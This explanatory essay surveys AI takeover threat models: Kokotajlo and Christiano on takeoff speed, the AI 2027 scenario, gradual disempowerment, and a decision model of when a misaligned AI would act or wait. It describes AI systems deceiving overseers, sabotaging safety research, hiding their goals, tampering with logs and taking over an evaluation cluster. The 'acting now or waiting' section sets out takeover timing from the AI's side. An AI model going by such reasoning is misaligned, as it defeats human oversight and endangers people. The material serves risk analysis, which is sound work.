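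Kokotajlo uses this example to argue against Christiano, who once described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 shrank by the same factor, control would be settled between 18 months and 15 years before growth took off. The example shows that power can change hands on a large scale while growth figures look ordinary, but one case can't establish that this is the usual order, and Kokotajlo himself warns against relying on it. He also takes Christiano's objection seriously.

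In 2020 he called it "reasonably likely" that the point of no return would come first, and described his view as a strong opinion, lightly held. In the review he says it will probably come first, and that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where it does. Both claims mean roughly that if AI ever pushes humanity past a point of no return, economic growth will probably still look normal when it happens.

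Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by what the world is like before the first potential point of no return. By his definition, a takeoff is slower if small failures give people warning shots to learn from, many people are alarmed, AI systems differ from one another instead of being copies of one model, several projects share the lead, and the world has already become strange. He admits that this definition is imprecise but prefers it to a precise measure of the wrong thing.

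One of Kokotajlo's scenarios would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition but a slow one by his own. In it, everybody is already frightened of AI, its applications are hugely profitable and there have been many warning shots, but installing the technology widely enough to affect world output takes years. A deceptive AI neutralises its opponents during that delay. Growth then jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent, with no period at 30 per cent in between.

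In the opposite scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AI is good at predicting people and quickly passes the point of no return, but it is too expensive to transform the economy. Economic growth speeds up gradually afterwards, and passes the doubling test when humans have already lost control.

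The autumn of 2026 looks more like the first scenario than the second. BetaKit quotes Christiano as saying that October's surge in mathematics was, for many people, "an extremely alarming warning shot". If humans lost control in 2027, it would happen under several of the conditions that Kokotajlo associates with a slow takeoff, but with almost none of the economic growth.

### The exchange with Yudkowsky

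Yudkowsky also thought that regulation would make *g* longer, and Kokotajlo later added the point to his post. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander summarises the 2021 exchange by saying that regulation and slow adoption delay the economic effects of AI but not a takeover. Companies need permission to sell a medical device or build a factory, but an AI system trying to seize control would act without permission.

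The argument is strongest in heavily regulated sectors. Christiano's point about short development cycles applies best to software, which companies can sell and update with few permits. But software is a limited part of world output, so even rapid adoption there might not double the total.

If Yudkowsky is also right that an AI would wait until it could hide all its intentions, weaker systems would give no warning. Christiano's view in 2018 was that systems worse at hiding their intentions would misbehave first, and developers would catch them.

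The evidence so far does not clearly favour either man. Infobae reports that the OpenAI agents that took over their evaluation cluster also tampered with logs and attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. They did not wait until they could do it undetected, and people found out. To that extent, weaker systems do give warning, as Christiano expected. But those agents were only pursuing a good score, so they had less reason to wait. Christiano also warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If that is common, each failure that developers catch and punish could make the next one harder to detect.

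Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their discussion in 2021 looking for something to bet on. This was difficult because their forecasts differed most about the final stretch before a takeover, when a bet would be hard to collect. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

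Yudkowsky was closer, but the result is modest evidence for his view. If one person thinks an event twice as likely as another person does, and it happens, the odds in the first person's favour should only double. Someone who began evenly divided between the two would end up at two to one. The result also concerned how fast AI abilities would rise, not whether growth or loss of control would come first, and they made no bet on that order.

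### Christiano's route from automated research to loss of control

Five years later, Christiano (2026) set out his own version of the danger in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September. The statement begins with the automation of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to automate this work fully within 18 months. Christiano's own estimate ranged from several months to several years.

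Once AI does all the research, any improvement in algorithms or training also improves the AI researchers and lets a company run more of them on the same computers, so they find further improvements. This loop could stop because good ideas may become harder to find, or because experiments need computing power that better researchers cannot create. Christiano says the evidence is very uncertain but suggests that the loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. That would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves rapidly on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

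Christiano thinks that within six months of full automation, such an explosion could produce more algorithmic progress than the field has made in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be about 18 times the average pace over the period. Rodriguez reports that METR measured a speed-up of about twofold at Anthropic. Most of the acceleration Christiano describes would therefore have to come from the feedback loop getting stronger as humans leave it, which nobody has yet observed.

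The second part of his argument is about motives. Companies train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards results that score well. Researchers have long worried that this could teach an AI to undermine human control, gather power and hide what it has done, because these can earn it more reward. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical. In October he told reporters that such events had so far done "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. He feared the harm would be irreversible if much more powerful systems, trained on a wider range of tasks, behaved in the same way.

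An intelligence explosion would make this harder to fix. Developers would have less time to test each generation, and the systems would be more dangerous if the tests missed something. Christiano also expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for humans to follow, so people would have to rely on AI to check other AI. If the checkers have the same faults as the systems they examine, humans could lose track of the process while still formally in charge. He expects developers to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust ways to align it, and he thinks most people could then die.

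None of this requires AI to have spread through the economy. In the interview with Patel, Christiano explains why a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. The lectures list advantages such a system might have, namely hacking, persuasion, new weapons, and control of robots and other infrastructure. They also explain why people might fail to switch such systems off. According to BetaKit, Christiano said that a country or company that gave up its AI would run risks while others kept using theirs, and that AI could disrupt attempts to agree on a shutdown.

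He hopes that the same process will also solve the problem. Patel summarises the plan as better graders and fewer rewards for cheating over the next few generations of models, after which AI systems would work out how to align their successors during the explosion. Christiano does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence. Under this plan, developers would also need AI researchers they could trust before they had a proven way to make AI trustworthy.

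### How likely Christiano thinks it is

In September Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. In November he put the risk over the next year nearer 10 per cent than 1. Constantin (2026) reports this as about 10 per cent, under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. That figure would mean his estimate had more than doubled in two months.

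It may have risen by less. Small probabilities are most naturally compared as ratios, and by that measure 4 per cent is already closer to 10 than to 1, because 10 is two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1. He could therefore have used the same words in September. But he was clearly more worried by November. Infobae reports that his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress rose from 50 per cent to about two thirds over those two months, based on data in which he had low confidence.

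Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year fits reasonably well with his view that the takeover risk at full speed would be significantly more than 10 per cent. If humans lost control in half the cases where superintelligence arrived, the risk would be about 17 per cent. The lectures' estimate of roughly even odds of takeover on the fastest path can be much higher because it has no one-year limit, and Christiano says much of the risk lies beyond the next year.

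He also says that no model or set of past cases could make any of this more than subjective opinion. The arithmetic can show only that his opinions are consistent with each other.

### Shorter dates, or a different view

Christiano still holds much of his 2018 view. He still expects weaker systems to show what stronger ones might do, and he told his Toronto audience that the field was seeing roughly what one might expect shortly before something very bad happened. He had already described a short transition in an earlier interview with the podcast Bankless. According to Stiripesurse's *Viitorul nu sună prea bine*, he said he tended to imagine about a year between AI systems being a fairly big deal and change accelerating, and then accelerating again. He put the chance of a takeover that killed many or most people at 10 to 20 per cent.

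The role of the economy in Christiano's account has changed. In the Bankless interview, he said the most likely way for people to die was that AI systems already deployed throughout daily life all turned on them, which requires wide adoption first. In the September statement, the danger comes from automated research, and he does not mention economic growth, either as a stage on the way or as a source of warning. Mowshowitz quotes him telling Patel that there was very little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth".

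He has shortened his timelines, and the shortest leave no room for a four-year doubling, so on those he has also given up the order of events that made his essay distinctive. He always allowed for a fast takeoff, even when he was arguing for a slow one. But he also gives a two-in-three chance that superintelligence does not arrive within the year, even without a slowdown. If it takes several years longer, growth could still come first, which is consistent with his recent warnings.

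### Fast research or slow adoption

The invented cases below use the two delays and the two sets of abilities in Kokotajlo's argument to show how much each route depends on the pace of research. In each case, the abilities that would speed up growth appear in year 0, and a point of no return comes six months after the abilities that would cause it.

| Invented case | Abilities that could end human control appear | Time for AI to affect growth | Growth speeds up | Point of no return |
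|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow research, slow adoption | Year 4 | 5 years | Year 5 | Year 4.5 |
| Slow research, fast adoption | Year 4 | 2 years | Year 2 | Year 4.5 |
| Fast research, slow adoption | Year 1 | 5 years | Year 5 | Year 1.5 |
| Fast research, fast adoption | Year 1 | 2 years | Year 2 | Year 1.5 |

Growth comes before loss of control only when AI research is slow and adoption is fast. Christiano assumed these conditions in his 2018 essay, and his reply to Kokotajlo about short development cycles amounts to saying that they hold. The reply depends on companies deploying the last useful generation of AI in less time than laboratories take to build the next dangerous one. The intelligence explosion he now fears would speed up research enough to eliminate that difference.

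Slow adoption alone can also put loss of control first, as in the top row, but if AI took four years to affect growth instead of five, growth would come first by six months. The effect of fast research depends less on how quickly businesses adopt AI. In the bottom two rows, the point of no return arrives within 18 months of the AI appearing, so growth could give no more warning than that even if every business adopted it on the first day. At that pace, the order of the two events matters less than how soon both come.

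Some of the evidence Christiano uses for fast research also supports slow adoption. Infobae reports that he cited a Center for AI Safety test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. A year earlier AI systems had completed fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably, and by November they completed around 40 per cent. People pay for this kind of work, so AI with obvious economic value already exists, yet world economic growth has hardly changed. This fits Kokotajlo's claim that useful abilities can exist for some time before they affect output. It may also mean that success on a test overstates how useful a system is in a real job. Naam makes a similar argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally.

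Only the feedback loop in Christiano's argument requires research to be fast. Training by reward could produce misaligned systems at any pace, and people could lose the ability to follow automated research over ten years as well as over one. If the loop were weak, those problems would remain, but developers would have longer to notice and correct them, and the economy would have longer to change. Kokotajlo's routes to losing control through politics, persuasion and hoarded technology would also remain possible, since none depends on an intelligence explosion.

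Slow adoption would also hinder a misaligned AI, because an economy that had barely adopted AI would have few capable robots for it to take over.

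## The view that a misaligned AI would wait until it no longer needs humans

A misaligned AI that lacked robots could wait for people to build them instead of seizing them. Several writers think this is among the most likely ways a takeover would happen. In this scenario, the AI does good work for years, so people let it run factories, power plants and weapons, and it turns on them only once it can keep its own machines going.

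On this view, the decisive loss of control comes before AI outperforms humans across the economy, when people come to rely on a misaligned AI they can no longer remove. The loss becomes visible only after AI has outperformed them, when the misaligned AI turns on them.

### Why a dependent AI would behave well

An AI that attacked people while it still relied on their power stations and chip factories would lose access to them even if the attack succeeded, and its operators would probably switch it off if the attack failed. By behaving well, it gives up little in comparison and may persuade people to grant it more power.

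Alexander's December 2026 essay describes three ways an AI could kill everyone. It could release a pathogen, which makes sense only if it doesn't care about its own survival. It could invent molecular machines that copy themselves and grow into an industry of their own, though Alexander compares this to technology from the year 10,000 and says it may be physically impossible. Or it could wait until it no longer needs humans, which works even if the other two don't.

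In the third case the AI acts just like today's models. Safety researchers report that their probes are detecting worrying thoughts, but the probes always detect some, and the company is afraid of losing to China. It spends six more weeks on safety and releases the model. The AI then takes most jobs, armies replace soldiers with drones, and factories fill with robots that can make more robots. By some point in the 2030s, or later on more sceptical forecasts, robots outnumber people, and the AI can kill everyone by any method without its data centres losing power.

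A research team that started out sceptical identified a similar condition. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, writes that his team concluded an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of causing it, control of the necessary physical systems, people willing to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without humans. It would need that last ability to finish the killing, because a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive.

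Vermeer's conditions are for extinction, though, and an AI could take control without meeting all of them. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in secure control would have no reason to hurry. It could kill people centuries later or not at all.

Even an AI whose only goal is reward might have a reason to wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers how such an AI could get the maximum reward forever by tampering with the system that provides it. People would switch the AI off if they noticed, so it would wait to tamper until it had a workable plan for taking over.

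Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most plausible takeover story may be one where "humans give the AIs everything they need". In this story, the AIs sabotage the experiments that would reveal or correct their goals. They also cure diseases and build up industry, and most people conclude that those who worried about AI were wrong. The AIs do nothing aggressive unless humans get in their way.

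Greenblatt also describes a "sudden robot coup", in which the United States and China build robot armies to compete with each other and the armies then seize power. This could happen while human forces still looked stronger, if the AIs had found a way around the off switches. In this scenario, the AIs wait until people have armed them but act before robots have replaced everyone.

### When control passes in AI 2027

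The most detailed scenario in which an AI waits is AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025. Alexander is one of the co-authors, so his essay is not independent support for it. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its research and comes to depend on Agent-4, an AI secretly working against the company. Safety staff become suspicious, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

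| Date in the story | What the AIs are doing | What people see |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2027 | Agent-4 sabotages some safety research | Suspicious test results, a leaked memo and a public outcry |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals | Excellent test results |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but waits | A booming economy and friendlier politics |
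| 2028 | Agent-5 directs the building of factories and weapons | Job losses, generous payouts and, by the end of the year, a million new robots a month |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor | A peace deal and cures for most diseases |
| Mid-2030 | The successor releases biological weapons | Most people die within hours |

In AI 2027, Agent-4 never tries to escape from its data centre because OpenBrain will let it design the next model as long as it seems trustworthy, and it values that more than escaping. In the race ending, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps advising officials and making itself indispensable. The race ending describes that December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Humans discover the AIs' intentions about two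 and a half years later.

By Cotra's thresholds, humans lose control after AI reaches supremacy in research but before it reaches supremacy in production, and before the robot economy has really started. In June 2027 the AIs have made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress ten times faster, so losing them would cut that progress by 90 per cent, while losing the remaining human staff would cut it by half. AI has therefore passed parity in research. It probably reaches research supremacy by September, when a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. It reaches production supremacy around 2029, when people realise they are obsolete.

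The point of no return could come even earlier by Kokotajlo's definition, when the committee votes to carry on. At that point the safety researchers have lost the argument and can only hope they were wrong.

People in the story get plenty of warning in 2027, when the memo reaches the *New York Times*, members of Congress issue subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. By 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but people trust them more with every week that passes without an attack. They don't learn that the AIs are hostile until well after they learn that they are powerless.

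The order of events in AI 2027 matters more than the dates. The scenario now includes a note that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. In a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028; the scenario has a similar milestone in March 2027.

The story is less convincing when Agent-4 succeeds in giving Agent-5 the goals it wants. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that a company with a real AI like Agent-4 would have just failed to give that AI the goals the company intended. The AI would have to succeed at the same task in secret, with less chance to check its results. It might not even know what it wanted its successor to value. If Agent-4 had failed, waiting would have gained it nothing, because OpenBrain would have replaced it with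 an AI that had other aims.

### Acting now or waiting

In a simple model, a misaligned AI can either try to take over now, with probability *p* of success, or wait. If it waits, it has probability *s* of still being able to try later with its goals intact, and a later attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If the AI values success equally whenever it comes and places no value on any other outcome, waiting is better when *s* × *q* is greater than *p*.

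The main things that reduce *s* are the chances that people discover the AI's goals, replace it with a newer model with different goals, or halt AI development and use the time to find out what they have built. In the invented cases below, an early attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and a later one 95 per cent.

| Invented case | Chance of lasting until later (*s*) | Chance of success by waiting (*s* × *q*) | Better choice |
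|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery is the only risk | 80% | 76% | Wait |
| Developers will probably replace the AI too | 8% | 7.6% | Wait |
| Replacement is likely and so is a halt | 3.2% | 3% | Act now |

The AI in the middle row has only a one-in-ten chance of avoiding replacement, but it should still wait because its chance of succeeding today is even lower. It should act early only if *s* is below *p*/*q*, or about 5 per cent. An AI with a 30 per cent chance of succeeding today should act early if *s* is below 32 per cent.

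The chance of a successful takeover is *p* or *s* × *q*, whichever is larger. It falls from 76 per cent in the first row to 7.6 per cent in the second and 5 per cent in the third, where the AI attempts a takeover early instead of waiting. Making the AI's future less secure therefore reduces the risk to people, but not below *p*. Reducing it further requires making early attempts less likely to succeed. People should also expect the danger of an early attempt to be greatest just before a planned halt.

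Greenblatt hopes to put AIs in roughly this position. If safety research improves faster than the AIs do, a misaligned AI must either act early, when people are more likely to catch it, or keep doing useful work until it has missed its chance. He lists other reasons an AI might act early, including impatience and worry about rival AIs. But he warns that AI could instead improve faster than the safeguards, in which case an AI's chances would improve the longer it waited.

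The case for waiting depends entirely on that improvement in the odds. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that can take over at any time and always succeeds, but incurs a fixed penalty. In one example, the AI earns one unit of reward per time step, values each step at 99 per cent of the one before, and faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step. Cooperating for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 units. Taking over is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99), or 99 units, minus the penalty. The AI should therefore take over at once if the penalty is below about 49 units, and never if it is higher. Waiting and then attacking is never the best plan, because the odds are no better later and the AI might be shut down in the meantime. In the notation above, *q* equals *p*, so *s* × *q* can't exceed *p*.

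If the AI's odds of success do improve with time, it has to decide how long to wait. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that it would weigh how fast its chances were growing against how fast training was changing its goals. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the AI's chance of getting through that year is greater than this year's chance of success divided by next year's. An AI whose chance of success will rise from 10 to 20 per cent can accept a risk of up to 50 per cent of not getting through the year, but only about 5 per cent if its chance will rise from 90 to 95 per cent.

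An AI should get less patient as it gets stronger, unless its position is also getting safer, as it is in AI 2027. By 2029 in that scenario, the joint successor has no rival and has captured the governments that might have stopped it, so it can wait to raise its chance of success by the last few percentage points. A less secure AI might act against humans long before it could do without them.

The forum post predicts that the first attempts will come from weaker AIs than people usually imagine, because those AIs can't count on keeping their goals. If an AI has learned to give its trainers whatever they want, its real goals may be partly protected because they no longer affect its scores. But for the same reason, nothing in training holds those goals in place. One commenter doubted that such early systems would reason well about this, and expected some to break out early and others to wait,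 whether or not it was wise.

An AI that is unlikely to take over whether it acts now or waits might also make a deal. Redwood Research imagines a misaligned model in 2028 that has less than a 1 per cent chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Without a deal, it quietly sabotages safety research but never attempts a takeover, and a more capable misaligned model later attempts one. The proposal is to pay the first model, through a foundation that would look after its interests, to reveal its goals and stop the sabotage. If the AI valued a deal at a twentieth of a takeover and thought there was an even chance that people would keep their word, the offer would be worth 2.5 per cent of a takeover to it, which is more than a 1 per cent chance of taking over. Redwood Research considers making the offer credible the main obstacle, partly because developers also train AIs on made-up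 facts to see how they react.

### How long the wait would be

How long an AI would have to wait depends on when AI could become self-sufficient, which Cotra and Lee debated in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026. Cotra thinks AI will probably become self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent, and the chance of it never happening at 10 to 20 per cent.

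Lee reasons from his experience reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, although he can't think of any major hardware breakthrough they needed. He suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits held them back. Waymo's driverless cars now work too, and he expects they will still take years to replace most taxis.

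Lee thinks humanoid robots are a harder case. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can heal, and a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying, however good its software. He thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to hundreds of millions of affordable, easily repaired machines. Meanwhile, it will usually be cheaper to have a specialised robot do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and pay a person to do the rest.

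Cotra answers that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that these robots mostly lack good enough brains. If AI supplied them, the robots could become useful quickly, and production would grow. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip conventional robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

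They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee says that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on this kind of know-how, because chip production limits the AI industry and automating it would be profitable. She also expects later AIs to be better at working things out by trial and error.

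Lee's example is good evidence that a working machine can take a long time to spread, but weaker evidence about AI production, because a faster chip factory could earn far more than a lunch delivery. Lee's reply is that people may still work in chip factories because the machines break in unexpected ways, and that their jobs would be the last to be automated.

In the model, whether the AI should wait depends heavily on how long the wait is. Suppose the AI has a 5 per cent chance each year of being found out, replaced or halted, and a 95 per cent chance of success once it is self-sufficient. If becoming self-sufficient takes ten years, waiting gives it a 57 per cent chance of success overall. If it takes fifty, the chance falls to about 7 per cent, and the AI should prefer any early attempt with better odds. Lee's forecast gives people more time, but it also gives a misaligned AI more reason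 to act while it still depends on them.

The AI might also act once it needs far fewer people. Cotra guesses that AI today depends on tens of millions of workers, and says that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough. Lee doubts the number could fall that far, because the jobs are scattered. If AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. But the workers need not know whom they are helping. In a 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said a superintelligence would at first pay millions of people to build its factories, and would coach unskilled workers through each step by phone.

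### Rivals, discovery and AIs with no reason to turn

By the time robots ran the economy, there might be many AIs with different goals. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the example of an AI at a second-tier company that expects a general AI uprising in a few years. It could hide its goals until then and join the uprising, but so many other AIs would be competing for power that it might get little or nothing. Waiting would therefore be worth less to it than in the simple model.

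Rivalry between AIs doesn't necessarily protect people. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs want different things but agree to cheat the humans together because they would rather not fight each other. Two parties can strike such a bargain more easily than thousands can. Alexander asks whether people might instead bargain with some AIs against the others, but leaves the question open. Greenblatt imagines two AIs in one company, each producing evidence that the other is scheming. Managers might not know which to believe, but they would have reason to suspect that something was wrong.

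A long wait also gives people a long time to notice that the AI is misaligned. Alexander warns that a control scheme has to work every time because the AI has to win only once. During the wait this is partly reversed, since catching the AI once is enough if people then act. The OpenAI agents that took over their evaluation cluster failed to keep the takeover secret.

Catching an AI doing something suspicious may not prove that it is misaligned. When the committee votes in AI 2027, the safety team has several suspicious findings, but each has an innocent explanation. Greenblatt wants developers to collect evidence that is harder to explain away. If a model tried to escape, for example, they could let it believe it had succeeded and watch what it did next. He still worries that a warning without serious damage would not provoke a strong response.

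An AI's good behaviour during the wait is evidence of good intentions only if people have a real chance of detecting bad ones. On 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt estimated about a 25 per cent chance that very superhuman AIs would be actively conspiring against people if developers took essentially no precautions. If a conspiring AI never slipped up, that chance would still be 25 per cent after ten years without exposure. If a conspiring AI had a 10 per cent chance of exposure each year (an invented figure), ten years without exposure would lower the chance to about 10 per cent.

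Greenblatt's figure also leaves a 75 per cent chance that the AIs are not conspiring, and many AIs would have nothing to wait for. In Saklakov's model, an AI that cared enough about not harming people would never gain by confronting them, however strong it became. Others might have goals too short-term for a takeover to help. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes, which is too little time to take over the world. An AI would wait ten years for robots only if it had a goal that would still matter then, so this view assumes more about an AI's motives than the view that it would strike as soon as it could.

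Training might produce AIs that care only about scoring well on the task in front of them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such AIs as safer in some ways but warns that longer-term ambitions could replace this motive. Another commenter on the forum post about waiting argued that AIs of roughly human ability would be more likely to trade with people, seek legal rights or argue openly for what they wanted than to plan a takeover.

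Misaligned AIs might also never attack humans. In Greenblatt's scenario, they attack only if people get in their way, which may not happen. They could settle space, lie about what they were doing there, and leave life on Earth comfortable, in which case humans would never find out that they had lost control.

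## The view that automated production itself ends human influence

People could also lose control even if no AI system tries to take it. On this view, companies, governments and private citizens hand over work and decisions because machines do them better or more cheaply. Once machines do nearly everything, institutions no longer need people, and people lose their influence over those institutions. AI surpasses humans economically first, and this causes the loss of control.

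*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It says that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But it gives more weight to these institutions' dependence on human labour and thought, which means they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. This constraint is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

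### What institutions need from people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the link with coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas produce it because customers pay for it, and customers can pay because they do useful work. If machines did that work, customers would lose the income from it, and businesses would have less reason to make what customers want.

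Businesses that kept people in charge would struggle to compete. A company can copy a good AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Rivals that let AI pick suppliers and investments would react faster. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to lose, which would make them even less useful. Humans could begin to lose influence before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people working with AI assistants will first outcompete people working alone. If the assistants skew their users' judgement, important work could depart from human values while humans still hold all the jobs.

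Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about mass education and the vote. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey, and soldiers can refuse to fire on protesters. AI could supply the revenue, through taxes on its profits, and take over surveillance, paperwork and fighting, with obedient drones that wouldn't refuse such an order.

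Oil-rich "rentier states" already show what can happen when a government funds itself without taxing many people. Saudi Arabia and Oman, both high-income countries, are evidence that such a government can keep its citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little say in how they are governed. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, claims that most people in rentier states live in abject poverty, and wrongly includes these two.

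Culture also depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competitors that, until now, could spread only through human minds. A belief that ruined everybody who held it would tend to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief going. In 2023, a moody, sometimes hostile personality calling itself Sydney appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. People posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text became training data for later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it may be an early case of a cultural pattern that lasts because machines reproduce it easily.

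### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on one another can work against people as easily as for them. Voters might hope to use the government to protect their jobs, or public opinion to restrain the government. But a company that grew rich by automating could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and grow richer. Tobacco companies did much the same for decades with human staff.

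Measures that protect people in one area can also weaken their influence in another. If the government used AI profits to replace lost wages, people would keep their incomes but would depend on the government for them, and the government would no longer need their work for its revenue. A government that policed AI-made propaganda would gain power over what its citizens believed. Giving voters more power over the government would help less if AI was already shaping what they wanted.

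*Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture at the start of this spiral because culture shapes the values people bring to politics and regulation. It claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections, but cites only a 2014 essay, which is weak support for such a large claim. The wider argument doesn't require the spiral to start with culture, because companies have a commercial reason to automate regardless of what their customers believe.

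*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that all the feedback in this account pushes in the same direction. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a society is unlikely to slide into disempowerment without serious conflict. Fear of AI could change events before AI does, much as depositors who believe their bank will fail can make it fail. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but a weaker reason to expect a safe outcome, since conflict could also push governments to automate their armies sooner.

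### Comfort without influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| Institution | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are rich, but most activity serves AI operations | People can't afford land, energy or food |
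| State | Services are good and elections continue, but votes change little | The state manages people as a nuisance, under laws they can't understand |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins | AI-made culture manipulates people or becomes unintelligible to them |

Relative disempowerment might be pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider reach than ever, but which have little influence over the states around them. Rapid economic growth could hide the loss of influence, because the usual measures of prosperity would all be rising.

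Absolute disempowerment could come about through ordinary price changes. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, model an economy in which landowners always receive a fixed share of output, for example 5 per cent. If machines raised output twentyfold, rents would rise twentyfold too. A tenant whose wages had only tripled could no longer afford the land that grew their food, while a landowner would do very well. Whether relative disempowerment becomes absolute therefore depends largely on whether people own property and can keep it.

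### Two similar accounts

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a similar decline. Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on who depends on whom, whereas Christiano starts from what machines can learn. Trial and error can teach a machine to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but not to help Bob work out whether he should, because nobody can measure that soon enough. As machines improved, society would get more of whatever it could measure. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers would convince them that their money was having an effect when it wasn't.

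People might never all agree that something had gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind in wealth and arms. Christiano calls this ending a "whimper". The essay also describes a "bang", in which training produces AI systems that seek influence and, like an AI that waits on purpose, behave well as long as that benefits them. During a war or a natural disaster, society might become unable to recover if many of these systems failed at once, and the systems would then stop cooperating. Or there might be no visible disaster, and generals might give an order one day and find that nothing happens.

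Christiano noted that the essay assumes AI is used fairly widely, and that such wide use becomes less likely the faster AI improves. If progress were fast enough, he expected the same problems to arise inside an AI laboratory instead. His recent warnings about automated research are close to that scenario.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat the same process as a matter of national security. Their passage on the "erosion of control" describes AI first writing emails, then running projects, then departments and supply chains, with people needing more AI at each stage just to keep pace. They argue that no government can take AI out of its armed forces, because a rival that kept it would win. Each step looks sensible to the people taking it. The passage is short and gives little evidence of how far this process has gone. Hendrycks and colleagues seem more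 worried about fully automated AI research, where they think losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people run it at full speed.

### The industrial explosion

How soon machines could outgrow people depends on the industrial explosion, the rapid growth of physical output once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Today a country gains little from building factories it can't staff, so it consumes most of what it makes. If factories could also build robots to staff them, their owners could reinvest nearly all their output in expansion.

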